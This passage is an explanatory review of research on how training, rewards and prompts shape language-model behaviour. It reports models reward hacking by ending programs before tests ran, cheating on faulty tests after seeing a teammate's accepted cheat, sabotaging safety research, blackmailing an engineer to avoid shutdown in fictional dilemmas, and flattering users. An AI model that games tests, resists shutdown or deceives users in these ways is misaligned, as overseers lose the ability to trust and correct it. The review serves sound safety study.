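MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2025. They used programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that a model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other situations, and some sabotaged safety research. The researchers then kept the reward and tasks the same but changed the system prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' broader misalignment nevertheless fell by 75% to 90% when they were tested without that prompt. Anthropic now uses the technique in training Claude.

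The reward can't explain this difference, because both groups of models earned it in the same way. But the prompt is not quite the only thing that changed, since a model that has permission to cheat may also write different responses to train on, and cheat sooner. The Spanish experiment isolates the effect of the prompt better, because the answers were fixed.

Outside attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, five times with each of two prompts. Models trained with either prompt ended up cheating almost every time. Those trained with an instruction that called cheating aligned behaviour scored about as well on alignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat, while those trained without it scored worse.

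In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained a smaller model six times, changing only the end of the system prompt. All six models learned to cheat, but inoculation brought no clear benefit, and models trained with it had the highest misalignment on two tests. The study is weak evidence against inoculation because it had only one run per prompt and little misalignment to prevent. It does show that the effect found at Anthropic may not be the same size in other models.

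Jose and Stastny also tried to convey the same message without a prompt, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The same message had opposite effects in the prompt and in the training text. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one kind of document, so a better set of documents might work.

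### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested what bad behaviour remains in models that seem to have lost it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on several mixtures of bad and harmless examples, then asked the models the usual questions with and without a reminder of the bad examples.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65%, when the prompt recalls coding |
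| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Under 0.4% | 25%, when the answer must be a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1%, when the question mentions a class |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |

The fish model gave harmless suggestions to someone bored on a road trip but sometimes gave misaligned ones to someone bored on a fishing trip. The third row qualifies the result of the educational control in the original insecure-code study. Asking for the flaws in the training requests prevents misalignment on ordinary questions, but in GPT-4.1 some of it returns when a question resembles those requests. In GPT-4o, misalignment on the same test was only 0.3%.

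Changing the prompt can also bring out misalignment in inoculated models. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the training examples matched facts about Hitler's life, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. When the training prompt was restored, they called themselves Hitler almost every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect, although it means the opposite.

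A prompt can revive a suppressed behaviour without making sense as an instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produced. This similarity predicted the strength of the effect better than the similarity of the prompts' wording did.

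These results come from supervised fine-tuning, mostly on answers that another system wrote. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt brought out misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1. Reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own answers and includes written reasoning, which may be why Anthropic's result looks better. Still, MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar in their own models. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model acted as an agent.

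### Examples in the prompt

Bad examples can also change behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. When they worked in teams and could read each other's earlier submissions, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

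Adding one accepted cheat to the record also raised cheating in other models, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

A cheat in the record shows agents a working method, and the word "accepted" may also look like permission. Vaid tried to separate these effects by changing only the label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. Permission can also increase cheating when agents have no example to copy. Single agents who had seen no cheat cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 cases without that sentence.

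This effect is narrower than emergent misalignment, because the agents cheated on programming problems and Vaid did not ask them about unrelated topics such as husbands or world rulers. Some of the effect persisted when the conversation moved on to another problem whose record was still empty. Agents that had earlier been shown an accepted cheat then cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The 70% rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation because the weights had not changed.

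### The persona account

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer one explanation for all these results. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect each training example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

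This is close to Bayes' rule. If $m$ is a malicious character and $h$ a helpful one, and the request itself favours neither, then

$$\frac{P(m\mid x,y)}{P(h\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(m)}{P(h)}\times\frac{P(y\mid x,m)}{P(y\mid x,h)}$$

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 10,000. Asked for ordinary code, a malicious programmer hides a flaw half the time, and a helpful one leaves a flaw by accident 1% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 50, so three raise them to 12.5 to 1. If the user asked for a flaw, both programmers would supply it equally often, so the odds wouldn't change. On this account, inoculation works by changing what the answer implies about whoever gives it. The numbers are invented, and gradient descent doesn't literally update odds this way.

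Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for personas inside GPT-4o by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity into many separate features. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, became more active in misaligned models. It is also active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

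*Persona vectors* (Chen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) presents a related method that takes a description of a trait, such as evil or flattery, and finds a corresponding direction in the model's activity. Marks and colleagues note that training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all move a model along these directions. If so, a prompt in use and a prompt in training may act partly through the same internal mechanisms.

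A sceptic can object that "persona" only names the pattern. We see a model recommend violence, flatter dictators and insult users, call this an evil persona, and then cite the persona to explain the violence. The account is also vague about what it rules out. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether the character explains all of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, which is different from replacing one character with another. It is also hard to see what sort of character becomes Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Marks and colleagues attribute comparable oddities, such as nonsense strings that make a model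 comply with harmful requests, to faults in how the model plays the Assistant. They may be right, but an account that can always appeal to faulty acting is difficult to test.

The best evidence that persona features are more than names for patterns of answers comes from experiments that change a model's internal activity directly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in aligned models and produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting single features in misaligned models returned their behaviour nearly to normal. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features can restore good behaviour but do little to cause bad behaviour, so the mechanism has more than one part.

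These interventions show that something inside the model causes the pattern, but not that it is a character. The evidence that it is a character comes from the feature's response to villains in ordinary text, which researchers can check separately from the misbehaviour the feature is meant to explain. But Vetter and colleagues found that bad characters in the training text are not enough. Fine-tuning on human-written documents selected for these features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did. This fits the idea that training has to show the Assistant behaving badly, though it could also mean that models generalise more readily between examples in the same format.

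### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, "independent of the underlying language model", which made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. According to another part of the statement, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update took place at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back outdated instructions. These were live for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy, they told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

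If xAI is right, the deployment context changed Grok's behaviour while the weights stayed the same. But the incident is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Nobody has published Grok's answers to the same posts with and without the old instructions. KnowTechie reports that Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok was "significantly improved", so something else may have changed only days earlier. The repair does not isolate the cause either, because xAI both removed the instructions and rebuilt the whole system. The company also had an incentive to blame old code rather than its model.

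Dubiński and colleagues tested a very similar instruction to tell it like it is, not fear offending people and reflect the tone of the post. It produced no misalignment in the original GPT-4.1, but a lot in the version inoculated on insecure code. Although the test didn't use Grok or posts on X, it casts doubt on whether the instructions would have had the same effect on every model. The incident may therefore have depended on the language model too.

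### Whether context is on a par with training

Misalignment in the Python-string experiment required both the fine-tuning and the prompt format. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when it had to reply in a Python string, and the version fine-tuned on 90% insecure code gave almost none without that requirement. When the fine-tuned version had to reply in a Python string, 25% of its answers were misaligned. As with the gene variant and the exposure, the effect can't be divided into a share for each cause.

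Training and prompts nevertheless do different things. Training determines the probabilities a model assigns to answers for every possible prompt, and a prompt only selects which of those probabilities apply. The same accepted cheat led gpt-5.6-luna to cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 to report the test. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with prompts containing an invented word, and similar prompts raised misalignment only after that fine-tuning. A full account of training would therefore cover how a model responds to every prompt, whereas a full account of the prompt gives no information about a model we haven't described.

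Defenders of the parity argument can accept this, just as Griffiths and Knight accepted that genes do things that temperature does not. It gives training a wider scope but doesn't make it the answer to every question. When one agent cheats and an identical agent in the next team does not, they have the same training but different records in front of them. Reward-seeking is similar, since a model can learn a general sensitivity to graders in training and still need something in the context to suggest what the grader wants.

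The wider scope is not specific to the training objective either. Tan and colleagues trained two models with the same loss and the same Spanish answers. One kept speaking Spanish to everybody, and the other went back to English. The difference came from a sentence placed before the answers in training.

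## Experiments that give different models the same later reward

Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage of training, so its effect may depend on what the model has already learned. Researchers can test this by giving the same reward to models with different earlier training. If the reward alone determined behaviour, those models would end up acting alike.

### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open Chinese mathematics model, on the same problems with several different rewards, each either 1 or 0. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

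| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics, produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The same random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

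The objective can't explain Qwen's improvement. When a fair coin decides the reward, the average reward is one half whatever the model writes, so every model does equally well. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model would make the starting model itself the optimum. The improvement must come from how training updates the model and from what the model had already learned.

The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of responses to each problem, then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Rewards decided by coin toss don't depend on the response, so these pushes should cancel out on average. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which blocks further pushes on a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to the lower limit of 72%, but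 it can never reach the upper limit of 108%. Clipping then blocks some downward pushes on this token and no upward ones, so a likely token tends to become even likelier. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this process could amplify the use of Python code. The model already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, that change alone would raise the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the observed gain.

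Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. One version of OLMo already wrote code in 98% of its answers, and it did worse with code than without it. Rewarding boxed answers made this OLMo model worse, but rewarding only boxed answers that contained no Python raised its score by 8.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited from the reward for boxed answers, but excluding answers with Python eliminated that benefit.

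### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Neither model could do this for any problem in a newer set. Qwen's pretraining text very probably contained much of MATH-500.

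Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. They also found that Qwen's score before training depended heavily on the prompt format, so some of the apparent learning on MATH-500 was only the model getting used to the test format.

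In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the model. As training with wrong rewards continued, Qwen gave higher probabilities to the answers to MATH-500 problems but became worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. The researchers could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular neurons in Qwen's middle layers, which is good evidence that recall contributes to it. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

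Memorisation may not fully explain these results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's responses are. It also disputes the clipping explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, the bias from clipping may be too small to matter, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

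### Two checkpoints trained on the same responses

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture, data and much else. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed most of these differences by comparing two checkpoints of a single OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses better and more task-focused text. They stored responses from each checkpoint, assigned random rewards to them, and trained both checkpoints on both sets. They ran each combination 16 times and tested the resulting models on newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

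| Who wrote the responses | Mean gain of the earlier checkpoint | Mean gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

In each row, the two models had the same architecture and trained on the same responses with the same rewards, so the difference between them comes from their earlier training. The later checkpoint leads by 3.9 points with one set of responses and 10.8 with the other. No fixed share of the gain is therefore due to the earlier training, as in Lewontin's argument about interacting causes.

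Individual runs varied widely around these averages. One run took the later checkpoint from 13.5% to 80%, while others barely changed it. In another experiment, the models wrote new responses during training and again received random rewards. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and even neighbouring checkpoints could differ widely.

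The effect of correct rewards also depends on a model's earlier training. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy were trained with the same correct rewards, and their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

The training prompts mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, one run's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%.

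### Character training against a reward for cheating

A random reward doesn't oppose anything the model has learned, so it can't show what happens when a reward favours behaviour that earlier training discouraged. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They first taught the model a constitution of five rules: never game an evaluation, be honest, avoid harm, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

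This character training used invented documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether answers followed the constitution. One version of the constitution told the model to follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. Another version justified the other rules by appealing to America's interests. After training, the models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company.

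Khursheed and colleagues then trained these two models and the original on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. They measured cheating on separate problems whose tests contradicted the task, so that a model could pass only by cheating. They instructed the models to stop and report such tests.

| Model | Cheating after training on the coding tasks |
|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 38% (3% before) |
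| Character-trained, rules assigned by the constitution | 52% |
| Character-trained, rules justified by American interests | 13% |

Character training did not prevent the cheating. The figures can't show whether it reduced the cheating, because each constitution was used in only one character training run and results varied a great deal between repeated runs on the coding tasks. Khursheed and colleagues consider the gap between 52% and 13% to be within that variation, so the gap isn't evidence that one justification works better than the other.

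They also tried to keep the models following the constitution during the coding training. About a quarter of the text in each step came from questions that rewarded the models for following its rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations. The models still cheated on the coding problems as much as before. After training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests, however, the two character-trained models cheated only 0.5% and 6.4% of the time. Coding practice in general therefore did not cause the cheating, although these tasks differed from the others in more than whether cheating was rewarded.

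A low starting rate of cheating gives little protection, because a rare cheat that works can spread quickly. Each training step had 320 attempts, 8 at each of 40 tasks. A model that cheated on 0.5% of them would produce 1.6 cheats per step, or about 80 over the 50 steps, even if the rate never rose. GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. If a cheat is the only one of eight attempts to earn a reward, the update gives it about 2.6 times as much weight as it gives each success in a group where half the attempts succeed.

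Some effects of character training survived. Khursheed and colleagues also gave the models short writing tasks with a flawed scoring method stated in the prompt, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used phrases like "grateful". Even after the coding training, the character-trained models gamed these tasks about half as often as the original model. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived too, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the later reward did not oppose it. In a separate experiment, rewarding answers to harmful requests also overcame the character training, though more slowly.

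### Earlier training that lasted

Earlier training has held up better where the later reward did not favour the opposite behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude on examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations worked just as well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and Claude only gave advice.

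The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. They then gave the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout this training. But the reward favoured the same kind of behaviour as the documents did, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the reward encourages it.

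Kutasov and colleagues found that reasons matter, while Khursheed and colleagues found that they make little difference. The two results are compatible because the reasons differed. Explaining why blackmail is wrong helps a model in many dilemmas, but telling it that honesty serves American interests is little help in a new one. The later training also differed, since only Khursheed and colleagues rewarded breaking the rules.

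*Alignment Pretraining* tested the influence of a much earlier stage of training. Its researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1% of the text was invented documents about AIs that behaved well or badly. In the main test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action. After pretraining, all the models went through identical supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

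| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before fine-tuning | Afterwards, with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 9% |
| With added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | Between the other two |

The documents about good behaviour still made a large difference after fine-tuning. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. If so, the same pretraining text can make behaviour better or worse depending on the training that follows. The later stages included no reinforcement learning, so these results can't show whether the benefit would persist under a reward that worked against it.

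Korbak and colleagues followed up this work in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), where the documents came shortly before the later training. Khursheed and colleagues report that some of the effects disappeared when the models were later trained for capabilities. They also cite Baines and colleagues, who found that a small fraction of conflicting fine-tuning examples could erase such effects.

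More encouragingly, Anthropic found that fine-tuning worked better when the model had first been trained on documents explaining how it should behave. This held with every number of fine-tuning examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded models for good conduct in realistic scenarios. Those models later resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training.

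Training can improve a model's test score without carrying over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like those in a test can suppress bad behaviour in them but "might not generalize well" to others. When they trained on dilemmas that closely resembled the test, the test score improved but the results of a broader audit did not.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

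On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

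The update changed the reward and also how training used memory and newer data. Many people remember only the bad reward as the cause of the bad behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have been enough to cause the behaviour. OpenAI did not publish a test of each change by itself, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

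Reports like this tend to attribute bad behaviour to whatever changed last, as xAI did when it pointed to a code update after Grok misbehaved. Only something that changed can explain why a model behaved well one week and badly the next, so this is a sensible way to find out what to undo. But it leaves out everything that stayed the same, including any tendency to please that the model already had from earlier training. To find out whether the ratings would have made any model flatter people, OpenAI would have had to apply them to models with different earlier training.

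### When a later reward overrides earlier training

The formula for the penalised optimum helps explain why an earlier difference between models may remain under a weak reward and seem to disappear under a strong one. Suppose one model cheats 3% of the time and another, after character training, only 0.5%. The same reward adds the same amount to the log-odds of cheating in both.

| Amount the reward adds to the log-odds | Model that starts at 3% | Model that starts at 0.5% |
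|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 82% | 43% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The remaining gap in the last row would be too small to notice in practice. These figures are invented and describe an ideal optimum, and a real run may stop well short of it. The model that started lower may then be further behind only because of its lower start, which would look like partial resistance.

A reward is therefore most likely to override earlier training when it consistently favours the opposite behaviour, the model sometimes produces that behaviour, and training goes on long enough. The coding experiment met all these conditions. A reward that supports the earlier lesson does not push the model to unlearn it, as with Claude's harmlessness training. If the model never produces the rewarded behaviour, the reward has nothing to strengthen. OLMo-2 had this problem early in pretraining, when even correct rewards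 raised its accuracy by only 0.4 points on average.

The formula doesn't predict what a model will do in situations that the later training doesn't cover. Khursheed and colleagues' models cheated on code but kept some of their resistance to gaming in writing tasks, which suggests that the reward changed a habit in one kind of task more than the models' overall character. But their preference for America faded without any reward against it. Later training changes weights that many behaviours share, so it can also damage a trait by accident.

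## What can be predicted from the training objective alone

If the training objective is privileged in explaining behaviour, someone who knows the objective and little else should be able to correctly predict how models with different data and architectures behave. Researchers have tried to make such predictions about improbable text, false statements and confidence.

### Improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that we should study language models by asking what problem they were trained to solve, as biologists do with animals. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. A language model's problem is to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues inferred that models would do worse when the correct answer is improbable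 text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

Decoding a shift cipher is such a task. The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding only requires counting back the same number. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but 13% when it was a scrambled sentence such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

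Bayes' rule shows why this could happen:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{cipher})\;\propto\;P(\text{cipher}\mid\text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

For a perfect decoder the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. An imperfect decoder leaves several answers open, and the more probable text then has an advantage. GPT-4 decoded a message about names being "chanted for security reasons" as "changed for security reasons". Suppose the letters favour "chanted" by 18 to 1, but "changed" is 1,000 times as common in such a sentence. The model will then prefer "changed" by about 56 to 1. (These odds are invented.)

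*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to five models and also compared common tasks with equally simple rare ones. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50% with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and under 3% with every other shift. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

The loss formula does not contain the number 13. McCoy and colleagues identified the common cipher shifts by counting them in a large collection of web text. If forums had settled on 12, the same loss would presumably have produced a peak in accuracy at 12. They acknowledge this by including the training text and the architecture, as well as the task, in their definition of the "problem". They also expect other objectives for modelling text to produce the same sensitivity to probability, so next-word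 prediction may not be needed for it. The objective therefore supports the general prediction that probable text is easier for a model, but the corpus determines which text is probable.

### Tests on later models

Further training has weakened the effect but not eliminated it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks nearly vanished on the original tests but reappeared on harder ones, such as sorting words that all begin with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

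Rare shifts have since become much less of an obstacle. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting decoded 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. But the test used only single words from the most probable group, so it can't show whether improbable answers remain harder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that o4-mini, another reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a cipher that is rarer in training text than the Caesar cipher.

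Familiar text can also mislead a model. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they failed its altered version. The models all ran without extended reasoning, which probably matters, because *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models did better than others on similar altered puzzles. Every model also improved when the puzzle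 no longer resembled the famous original.

In both cases the corpus determines where the model fails, and later training with a different objective can remove much of the failure. McCoy and colleagues accept that later training can have this effect, and conclude that a complete analysis has to cover every kind of optimisation applied to a model.

### A lower bound on false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for base models. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements, such as the three wrong birthdays one model gave for Kalai.

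They begin by turning a language model into a judge of answers. Let $E$ be the set of plausible wrong answers to a question and $V$ the set of valid ones. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues test the judge on an even mix of true answers from the text and wrong answers picked at random. If every question has the same number of answers of each kind, the model's own error rate satisfies

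$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers its judge accepts and how often those answers occur in the text.

Suppose a model answers questions about ten people's birthdays, each equally often. It has learned eight of the dates, but the other two people were missing from its training sample. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The judge marks the right date as wrong for the two missing people. Those two dates are 20% of the true answers and therefore 10% of the mix, so the first term of the bound, which is twice the judge's error rate, is 20%.

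| What the model does about the two missing people | δ | Lower bound | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 20% | None | 20% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 20% | None | 0% |

A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, but only because it is miscalibrated. If the training text always gives a date, this model gives the right date zero probability, so its log loss is infinite. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates has a loss of only $\log 365$, or about 5.9, on each question.

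The general argument for a small $\delta$ is short. Let $A$ be the set of accepted answers, which have total probability $\hat p(A)$ in the model and $p(A)$ in the text. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by $s$ and rescale everything to sum to one. The average log loss changes by

$$-p(A)\log s+\log\big(1-\hat p(A)+s\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

and at $s=1$ the slope of this is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$, whose size is $\delta$. Unless $\delta$ is zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training should find it.

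So the loss makes $\delta$ small, while the data determine how many facts the model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this number with a method due to Alan Turing, using the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, written $\text{sr}$. For facts that follow no pattern, and with $N$ training examples, they prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

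If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once and $\delta$ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. With ten thousand, the bound gives no minimum above zero. If every birthday appeared at least twice, $\text{sr}$ would be zero and the bound would give no minimum above zero for any number of examples, although the loss function would be the same.

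The proof also needs assumptions about the facts. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes that without a further assumption about the probabilities of facts, this version becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

Architecture can also set a lower bound on error. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, an old design that chooses each word from only the two before it. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", so if both are equally common, it must get the next word, "her" or "his", wrong at least half the time. Neither more training text nor a different loss can remove this bound.

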